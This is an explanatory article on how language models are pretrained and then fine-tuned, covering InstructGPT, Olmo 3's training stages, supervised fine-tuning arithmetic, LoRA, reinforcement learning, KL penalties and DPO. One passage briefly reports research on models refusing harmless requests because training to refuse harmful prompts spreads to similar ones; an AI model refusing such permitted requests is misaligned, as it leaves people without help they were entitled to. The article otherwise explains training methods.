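# Pretraining and fine-tuning in language models, and what the second stage can and cannot control

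## Pretraining and fine-tuning in outline

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it in two broad stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large and mixed collection of web pages, papers and code. During fine-tuning, the developers train it further, on much less material, until it behaves the way they want, most often as an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all went through both stages.

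### What the model computes

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Given a prompt, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end of the text.

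The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers by which it multiplies and adds its way from input to output. They start out random, and training consists of adjusting them. For that, developers need a measure of how wrong a prediction was, which they call the loss. In text prediction it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

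loss = −ln p(next token | all tokens before it)

Say the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model, given the first five words, puts a probability of 0.2 on "Paris". The loss is then about 1.61. At a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.11, and at certainty zero. The training program averages this figure over a large batch of text and then takes a gradient step:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

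Here θ is the full list of weights and L is the average loss. The gradient ∇L has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Subtracting the gradient, scaled by the learning rate η, moves every weight slightly in the direction that makes the batch more probable. Nobody enters grammar or geography by hand; the model learns what it does of each because doing so lowers the loss.

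A base model is the model at the end of pretraining, before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning continues from there with the same kind of step, but uses different data and sometimes replaces L with a different quantity.

### One prompt, two models

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, contains an example that is now widely used. InstructGPT is a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, a base model from 2020. OpenAI gave both models the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." In the published output, GPT-3 responded with a list of further instructions, which were to explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old, then relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone could see.

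A line like that prompt could easily appear in a list of exercises or essay topics, where the next line is likely to be another exercise, so GPT-3 was not malfunctioning. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model predicts the pattern that would follow if the words appeared on a random web page.

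The example also doesn't prove that GPT-3 lacked the ability to answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who give the full account of the experiment in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, also asked both models what a list in a short piece of code was for. The GPT-3 output they printed is a set of multiple-choice options with no answer, but they note that GPT-3 does answer the question about half the time. A better prompt alone also closed part of the gap between the models. Judges preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when GPT-3 had only the request, but 71% of the time when the researchers put a few worked examples before the request, so that an answer became the natural continuation.

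### From transfer learning to assistants

Transfer learning, in which a network uses what it learned on one task to help with another, is much older than language models. Bozinovski (2020), in *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976*, traces it to work first published in 1976, though researchers often date it to the early 1990s. Pratt (1992), in *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, took the weights of a network trained on one problem, rescaled them by their estimated usefulness for a related one, and trained from there. These networks learned significantly faster than networks that started from random weights.

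By the late 2010s, computer vision researchers rarely trained networks from scratch. They fine-tuned ones that had already learned to classify a large set of photographs. Language researchers were slower to adopt this approach. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had fine-tuned a language model in 2015, but their method needed millions of documents from the target field to do well. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) argued that the idea was sound but that careless fine-tuning erased what the model had already learned. Their method, ULMFiT, used smaller training steps for the network's lower layers and began training the layers one at a time, starting from the top.

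They pretrained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued text prediction on documents from the target task, and then trained a classifier, for example to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Even this early version had a middle stage between general pretraining and the final task. With 100 labelled reviews, the classifier matched one trained from scratch on ten times as many. When the method could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, the classifier matched one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled reviews.

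In June 2018, OpenAI published the first GPT model, which applied the same order of training to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. That October, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced *BERT*, a model that learned from the context on both sides of a word, where GPT used only the words before it. They added a single output layer for each new task, fine-tuned the model, and obtained the best results to date on eleven tasks. In each of these cases, fine-tuning produced a model specialized for one task, so a laboratory that wanted to handle eleven tasks needed eleven fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model.

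InstructGPT used the second stage differently, to train a model to follow users' instructions helpfully and safely across whatever requests came in. Ouyang and colleagues observed that this is a different objective from predicting the next token of a web page. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce them (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), using some 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network to predict the rankings. Finally, the model wrote its own answers to another 31,000 prompts, and the team used reinforcement learning (RL) to make the answers that the second network scored highly more likely.

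The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Although over 96% of the fine-tuning data was in English, the largest InstructGPT model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code. It sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages. The team reports these last results from selected examples, without counts, so they show that the training could carry over but give little indication of how often it did.

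### The stages of a documented model

Most leading companies publish few details of their training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases everything, including the data, so its Olmo 3 is a convenient example. The figures below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and describe the version with 32 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Material | Amount |
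|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | The best of the pretraining text, with added mathematics, code, question-and-answer and instruction data | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with complete reasoning and answers | 2.25 million examples, 45.2 billion tokens |
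| Preference training | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts whose answers software can score | 104,869 prompts |

The first three stages all train the model to predict text, and together they produce the base model. The team ran midtraining on two copies of the model in parallel and averaged their weights. The long-context stage increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000.

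Human writers supplied few of the answers used in post-training, the developers' name for all training after the base model. Most of the SFT answers came from two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In preference training, the model learns to favour the better of two answers. The team took the better answer from a model with 32 billion weights and the worse one from a related model with 0.6 billion. In RL, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt. Software checked mathematical results against a reference and ran code against tests, while another language model graded open-ended conversation.

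The number of prompts is a poor measure of how much text RL involves, because the model writes most of the text. The run lasted 750 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 768,000 answers. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, so the model wrote over seven billion tokens.

Training the base model took about 47 calendar days, and post-training took about 9. Post-training's share of the computation was smaller than its share of the time, because the 9 days included repeated trial runs, evaluations and outages, often on a fraction of the machines. However, the team later continued the RL run for another 21 days on 224 processors, and the scores had not levelled off when the run stopped.

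### How far the two-stage picture holds

Dividing training into two stages is a simplification. Olmo 3 has six, and the content of pretraining and fine-tuning can overlap. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. Other developers do the same on a larger scale. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, reports 1.26 trillion tokens of midtraining per model, with sources that included collections their publisher had released for post-training. Stage names also vary. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) uses "annealing" for the phase that corresponds to Olmo 3's midtraining. Developers can also skip stages, as when Ettinger and colleagues applied RL directly to a smaller base model without SFT first.

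Midtraining also affects what the later stages achieve. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) applied identical SFT to a base model and to copies of it that had been midtrained on up to 500 billion tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, the copy with the full amount of midtraining had a first-attempt success rate 3.8 points higher than the model with none.

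Even the training objective changes gradually at first. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a step-by-step rerun of the training of an earlier, smaller Olmo model. Midtraining used the ordinary prediction loss, and SFT used the same loss but counted only the assistant's tokens. The objective changed more sharply after SFT, when the model was trained on preferences and then rewards instead of predicting given text.

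It is still reasonable to speak loosely of a first stage and a second. The first is a long stage of general text prediction that uses most of the resources. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this stage accounted for 90 to 95% of the base model's training computation in the previous generation of Olmo. Everything later starts from the resulting weights, uses far less data, and aims at something the developers have chosen.

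According to Ouyang and colleagues, the base model and the text it learned from, the fine-tuning examples, and the fine-tuning method together determine how the finished model behaves. That leaves open which properties fine-tuning sets and which the model inherits from pretraining.

In an early account released with InstructGPT, OpenAI said that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and can teach little that is new, because it uses less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. The figure is right for computation. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second), compared with 4.9 for SFT and 60 for the RL model.

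A training stage that uses relatively little data can still have a large effect. A single midtraining run of Olmo 3 used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, and the model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 48.4 to 66.8. We can't tell from these scores whether the run taught the model new mathematics or made its existing knowledge easier to access. Post-training changed some scores much more than others. Between the end of SFT and the end of the extended RL run, the score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, rose from 37.0 to 68.1, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 85.3 to 86.4.

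## How training on examples changes the model

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, is usually the first step after pretraining. It is also the easiest step to understand, because it uses the same loss function as pretraining.

### One training step

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the example answer is "Canberra." The training program joins them into one sequence, with marker tokens to show where the answer begins, and runs the whole sequence through the model. At every position the model outputs probabilities for the next token, given the example's text up to that point. The program looks up the probability that the model gave to each token of the answer and computes

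loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where x is the prompt and y_1 to y_n are the tokens of the answer. The program then adjusts the weights with a gradient step, as in pretraining, using the average loss over a batch of examples.

The sum leaves out the prompt tokens because developers want a model that answers questions, not one that writes them. This convention may not be the best one. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models with different weightings of prompt and answer tokens, using five base models and three sets of examples. The conventional weighting never gave the best average score on their five benchmarks. The best weighting for each combination of model and data scored, on average, 6.55% higher than the conventional one in relative terms. However, the researchers chose the best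 of 35 weightings by the same benchmark scores they reported, so some of that gain is probably luck. They also found that training on the prompts alone, without answers, often made a base model better at following instructions.

### The arithmetic for one token

The last layer of the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

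p_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}

If the target is token k, the loss is −ln p_k, which equals −z_k + ln Σ_j e^{z_j}. Its derivative with respect to a logit is simply that token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the target. Writing y for a list with a 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, the gradient is

∂loss/∂z = p − y

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, call this difference the prediction error.

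If a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. When the example's next token is C, the gradient is (0.665, 0.245, −0.910). Subtracting this from the logits gives 1.335, 0.755 and 0.910, which raises the probability of C from 0.090 to 0.295. A second such step would raise it to about 0.55. The table shows the result of one step for each possible next token.

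| Target | p − y | New probabilities of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.335, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.772, 0.159, 0.068 |
| B | 0.665, −0.755, 0.090 | 0.362, 0.551, 0.087 |
| C | 0.665, 0.245, −0.910 | 0.452, 0.253, 0.295 |

The three rows differ only in the position of the 1 in y. The calculation would be the same whether C began a correct answer, a false one or instructions for a burglary. The size of the correction depends only on how improbable the target was beforehand. Any judgement about which answers are good has to come from the people or programs that select the examples.

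Huang and colleagues' theory has the same symmetry. They define alignment as the probability that the model's answer falls in a chosen set, and derive how each training step changes that probability. The set can be anything, and swapping the wanted and unwanted answers changes only the sign of the equations.

Developers can also train a model away from an answer by reversing the sign of the step. In the example, one reversed step with C as the target lowers C from 0.090 to 0.022. It also lowers B from 0.245 to 0.190 and raises A to 0.788, although the training example contained no information about A or B. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, in which the probability taken from the unwanted answer goes mainly to the answer that was already most likely. The effect is stronger when the unwanted answer was improbable before the step.

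### What controls how far the model moves

The example applied the step directly to the logits, whereas real training changes the weights, and the logits change as a result. Nothing in the SFT loss keeps the weights near those of the base model, although developers can add a penalty for moving away. In *Finetuning*, their notes for a Columbia University course, Hewitt and Ma suggest that the most important restraint in practice is a small learning rate.

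The learning rate affects how much fine-tuning changes a model, as well as how fast it trains. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four base models of about a billion weights each at a range of rates, and compared them at points where they had reached the same training loss. At higher rates, the models' activations had rotated further from those of the base model, and the models scored lower on general tests. The researchers traced this to individual training steps. Lengthening a step increases the rotation roughly in proportion, but the drop in loss grows more slowly because the step starts to overshoot. Reaching a given loss in long steps therefore takes more total movement than in short ones.

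Training takes longer at a lower learning rate. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports on very small models that moved from English text to Spanish. At low learning rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. Lowering the rate further in this range no longer helped the model keep its English. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found a similar relation in models' behaviour. Its experiments fine-tuned models on data that kept only some of the rules behind their pretraining data, at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The models' use of the missing rules declined along the same curve at all three rates when plotted against steps multiplied by learning rate.

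A developer who looks only at the new task can easily choose too high a learning rate. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compares two settings that differed by only 1.03 points on a test of using software tools but by 9.27 points on the abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

The number of passes over the data also matters, because each pass adds steps and repeats the same examples, which the model may start to memorize. In a large set of experiments at Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*) found that the loss on held-out examples began to rise after about two passes, and that collecting more examples did not change this. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports up to 64 passes without this problem, but its models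 had gone through fewer than a thousand steps of pretraining, while Baseten's were finished commercial releases. There is probably no general rule, so developers need held-out examples to find the limit for each case.

The last thing developers can control is which version of the pretrained model they fine-tune. Rofin and colleagues took copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them all at the same learning rate. The later copies changed more. They were also "sharper", meaning that a small random change to the weights altered their predictions more. In one model, both effects appeared suddenly when its developers began to lower the pretraining learning rate. The researchers think the lower rate caused the sharpness, but say their evidence is mostly correlational.

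### LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each specialized version of a model is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that is now very common. Its name stands for low-rank adaptation. Most of a transformer's weights sit in large matrices, each of which multiplies an input vector to produce an output vector. LoRA leaves such a matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin ones:

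W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number. In practice, a constant, α/r, scales the product. Each row of A responds to one direction in the input, and the layer adds a multiple of the matching column of B to its output. At rank 8, training can give the layer eight such connections. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

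For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) at rank 8 trains two smaller matrices, A and B, which each contain 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, for a total of 65,536, or 0.39% as many. Every entry of the fine-tuned matrix W′ can still differ from the matching entry of W, but the entries can't vary independently, because 65,536 numbers determine all the differences.

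Hu and colleagues used adapters (the trained A and B matrices) of rank 4 on some of GPT-3's matrices, which reduced the file for each new version from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. A hundred versions, plus the one copy of GPT-3 they share, would take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Training also needed less than a third of the memory that full fine-tuning needs.

LoRA reduces computation by a smaller proportion. Training an N by N matrix in full takes about 3N² multiplications per token. A third of these produce the layer's output, a third carry the gradient back to earlier layers, and a third compute the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA avoids only the last third, and adds 6Nr multiplications for A and B. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning tools, therefore estimates that LoRA needs slightly more than two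 thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. For the matrix above, the figure is 67%.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better on the models they tried, including GPT-3. But *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) later reported that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning at the usual low ranks. It compared the methods on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompts and answers in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of plain text in another.

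Thinking Machines tested when LoRA can match full fine-tuning. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. On small and medium-sized sets of examples, LoRA of sufficient rank learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, as if they had run out of capacity. The lower the rank, the sooner this happened. LoRA also did worse with large batches, and raising the rank did not help.

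The choice of which matrices to adapt also mattered. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, which control how a transformer combines information from different positions in the text. Thinking Machines got clearly better results by adapting the layers between the attention layers, which contain most of the weights. An adapter on those layers did better than an attention-only adapter with about the same number of trained values, so the improvement was not due to size alone.

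A rough calculation shows when a LoRA adapter might be too small for its training data. Thinking Machines cite earlier work that puts a network's storage capacity at about two bits per weight, and estimate that typical training text contains about one bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of a Llama model with 8 billion weights has 0.7 billion trained values, so it could store about 1.4 billion bits. Five thousand examples of a thousand tokens each contain only about 5 million bits. The 20 billion tokens in Frankle and colleagues' larger setting and the 45 billion tokens of SFT data for Olmo 3 contain far more than the adapter could store. The calculation overstates the capacity needed, because a model can learn a skill without memorizing every example. Still, it is consistent with a result that *SRPO* (2026) quotes from earlier work, in which LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 13%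 after large-scale SFT.

O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest that a small gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning remains even with little data. In 72 matched comparisons, with 5,000 examples each and models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, LoRA's loss on held-out examples was never lower than full fine-tuning's. But LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Raising the rank helped up to about 64 and made almost no difference after that. For a company adapting a model to one task, a gap this small would rarely justify the cost of full fine-tuning.

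Many published comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning are hard to interpret because LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), full fine-tuning solved 20.4% of the problems within 64 attempts on a test of combining learned skills. LoRA solved 4.8% at the same learning rate and about 17.6% at four times that rate. The latter result was within the normal variation between runs of full fine-tuning. The rate can also be too high. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained models to recognize unsafe prompts, cutting the preset rate to a quarter raised LoRA's accuracy by 3.4 points and that of full fine-tuning by only 0.2.

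Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found that fewer than 30% of 64 earlier studies of LoRA and its variants had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it themselves for the original method and nine supposed improvements, the best scores of all ten were within one or two percent of each other. Researchers don't agree on how much higher the learning rate should be for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines recommend ten times higher, whereas O'Neill and colleagues measured a ratio of about 33, though they tested a coarse set of rates and used mostly short runs.

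LoRA and full fine-tuning can change a model differently even when the resulting scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave the weight matrices with very different structure.

### Where the examples run out

Whichever weights it trains, SFT measures the loss only on the examples. Hewitt and Ma point out that a large network with random weights can also reach a loss near zero on a typical set of examples, so pretraining isn't needed to fit them, but it helps on other prompts. They imagine training a random network and a pretrained one on questions about where universities are, including one whose answer is that the University of Pennsylvania is in Philadelphia, and then asking both about Pennsylvania State University. The random network may well answer Philadelphia, because the names are similar. The pretrained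 one has probably read about the other university and is more likely to give the right answer, State College. The training loss doesn't measure this difference, because both networks fit the examples.

In *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) worked out exactly how pretraining affects fine-tuning for a single attention layer with artificial data and a rank-one adapter. Everything that pretraining had failed to learn acted like extra noise in the fine-tuning data, and a single number for the strength of this noise was enough to describe how the quality of pretraining affected the result. It is unknown how far this applies to a full language model.

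The effect of an example on other prompts also has a formula. If the program takes a small step on prompt x with learning rate η, then the log-probabilities of the next token after a different prompt x′ change by approximately

−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · (p − y)

The last factor is the prediction error on the example. K measures how similarly the two prompts depend on the weights, and A (unrelated to LoRA's A) converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this equation to study models that refuse harmless requests. If K is large for a harmful prompt and a harmless one that resembles it, training the model to refuse the first also makes it more likely to refuse the second. Developers choose the examples and the learning rate, but K depends on the network that pretraining produced, and they can't easily inspect K for every prompt users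 might send.

Even on a familiar prompt, the examples cover only part of what can happen. During training, the model predicts each token from the example's own earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. In use, it continues from its own text, as Joshi and colleagues note, so the earlier tokens may be unlike those in the examples. If a model has an independent 1% chance at each token of writing something unlike the examples, only about 13% of its 200-token answers will contain no such departure. If the examples are all flawless solutions, they don't show the model how to recover from a mistake.

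One remedy is to train the model on text it has written itself. In self-distillation fine-tuning, the model writes its own answer, and a second copy of the model, which can see the example answer, supplies the target probabilities for each token. Joshi and colleagues compared this method with ordinary SFT on a 7-billion-weight model, tuning the settings of each for both new learning and retained ability. Self-distillation raised accuracy by 37.0 points on chemistry questions and 26.7 on bar examination questions, compared with 34.6 and 23.3 for SFT. Both methods gained 28.5 points on tool use. Self-distillation also did less damage to the model's other abilities.

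## How training on rewards changes the model

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, so developers need only a way to score them, not an example answer for every prompt as in supervised fine-tuning. Developers use RL where a good answer is easier to recognize than to write. They usually start it after supervised fine-tuning, when the model already produces some answers worth reinforcing.

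### The training loop

Each round of RL begins with a batch of prompts. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring system gives every answer a number called the reward, and the training program changes the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. In the next round, the changed model writes new answers.

A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. From the reward r_i of answer i, it computes an advantage:

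A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The program then takes roughly the same gradient step on that answer as supervised fine-tuning would, multiplied by the answer's advantage, A_i. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are right. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the program makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and the tokens in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

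The reward covers the whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long. It doesn't identify which tokens led to success, so training also reinforces any mistakes in a successful answer. Comparing answers to the same prompt partly corrects this. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show that GRPO makes a feature more likely if it is more common in the successful answers than in the failed ones, and less likely if the reverse is true.

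### Learned rewards and automatic checks

InstructGPT's rewards came from a second network, trained on human rankings. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual recipe. People compare two answers to a prompt, and the network, called a reward model, learns to give the answers scores r_1 and r_2 that predict the choice:

P(person prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(r_1 − r_2)})

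A difference of 1 between the scores corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer. This approach works for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. But the scores only estimate human preferences, and people differ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) notes that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only 72% of the time.

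For mathematics and code, developers can often use automatic checks instead, as with Olmo 3, a method researchers call RL with verifiable rewards. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL in practice, these checks take almost no computation and always give the same answer the same score, while a learned reward is easier to exploit.

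Automatic checks also make mistakes. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) list seven ways in which common checkers misgrade mathematics. Some read only the first boxed number and miss a later correction. Others reject "5, 3, 4" when the stored solution is "3, 4, 5", even if the order doesn't matter.

### The objective with a KL penalty

If a developer maximizes the reward alone, the best possible model gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answers, however odd or repetitive they are. The standard remedy is to charge the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy saved at the start of RL. For each prompt x, training then maximizes

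average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is an answer, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It is zero when the two models agree, and grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model found unlikely. The distribution that maximizes the objective has a simple form:

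π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^{r(x, y)/β} / Z(x)

The new probability is the old one times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with starting probabilities of 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001. A is wrong and gets a reward of 0, while B and C are right and each get a reward of 1. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probabilities of B and C by e², or 7.39, and leaves A's unchanged. Dividing the results, 0.900, 0.732 and 0.0074, by their sum gives the third row of the table.

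| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| β = 2 | 0.845 | 0.153 | 0.0015 | 0.155 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.446 | 0.0045 | 0.451 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.990 | 0.0100 | 0.9996 |

At β = 0.5, the KL divergence of the best distribution is 0.408, so the objective is 0.451 − 0.5 × 0.408, or about 0.25. The starting distribution would give 0.10. Reducing the probability of A to zero would give the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 1.15, for an objective of −0.15.

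B stays 99 times as likely as C at every β, because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. The reward determines the total probability of the right answers, which is divided among them in the same proportions as in the reference model. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the ideal update never makes a right answer less likely. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β = 0, the reference model drops out of the objective. Any division of probability between B and C is then equally good, including one that gives C no probability.

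### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to learn from human preferences without a reward model or an RL loop. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x). The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting that difference into the preference formula yields a loss that needs only the probabilities of the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l under the two models:

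loss = −ln σ( β ln [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^{−u}). Direct preference optimization (DPO) lowers this loss by taking gradient steps on a fixed set of comparisons. Each step raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. On tasks such as summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO matched or outperformed the full RL recipe. The model writes no new answers during training, so DPO can't find a good answer that is missing from the comparisons.

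### Where practice departs from the ideal

A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so no answer is impossible. In practice, though, an answer matters only if it appears in the samples. In a group of eight, the model in the example would write B at least once 57% of the time, but C only 0.8% of the time.

Gradient steps also favour B during training. If a step to raise the average reward were applied directly to the logits, each answer's logit would move in proportion to p_i(r_i − r̄), where p_i is the answer's probability, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. That is 0.0891 for B and 0.0009 for C, so B would soon be more than 99 times as likely as C. The KL penalty would eventually restore the original ratio, but training may stop long before that.

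Many developers use a very weak penalty, or none. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.0001, at which the ideal update would multiply the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by e^{10,000}. So the learning rate and the length of the run must be mostly what limits how far the model changes. NVIDIA's team also periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, because even this small penalty came to dominate the loss. In the ideal case, two rounds at β = 0.5, with the reference model replaced in between, would produce the same model as one round at β = 0.25.

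Finally, the formula treats every prompt and every complete answer separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Rewarding a success on one prompt can therefore make a similar approach more likely on another prompt that the model has never solved. If RL can teach a model something new, it probably does so this way.

### Whether RL adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If RL only raises success rates like this one, the RL model should be far ahead on the first attempt, but the base model should catch up as k grows.

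Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They trained the RL model for images themselves and used other groups' models for mathematics and programming. The RL models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version within 128 attempts.

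Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 arithmetic problems it solved least often, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. On a 2024 competition exam, the RL model solved almost no problems that its base model could not. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers raised the success rate no matter how many attempts were allowed.

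In the researchers' own RL run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The ideal update can't cause this drop on a training prompt, since it makes every right answer more likely, so the cause must be some way in which real training differs from it. The lack of a KL penalty doesn't fully explain the drop. When the researchers added one with β = 0.001, first-attempt accuracy was similar and pass@128 was much lower.

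Longer RL runs might teach a model to solve problems that its base model cannot, but the evidence is mixed. NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems, and reported first-attempt gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers in the required format, and the report includes no test that allows many attempts per problem. A related paper, ProRL, claims that long training enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve with extensive sampling. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues collected 181 competition problems, each of which at least one of about twenty models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, and the model from NVIDIA's project did poorly on them.

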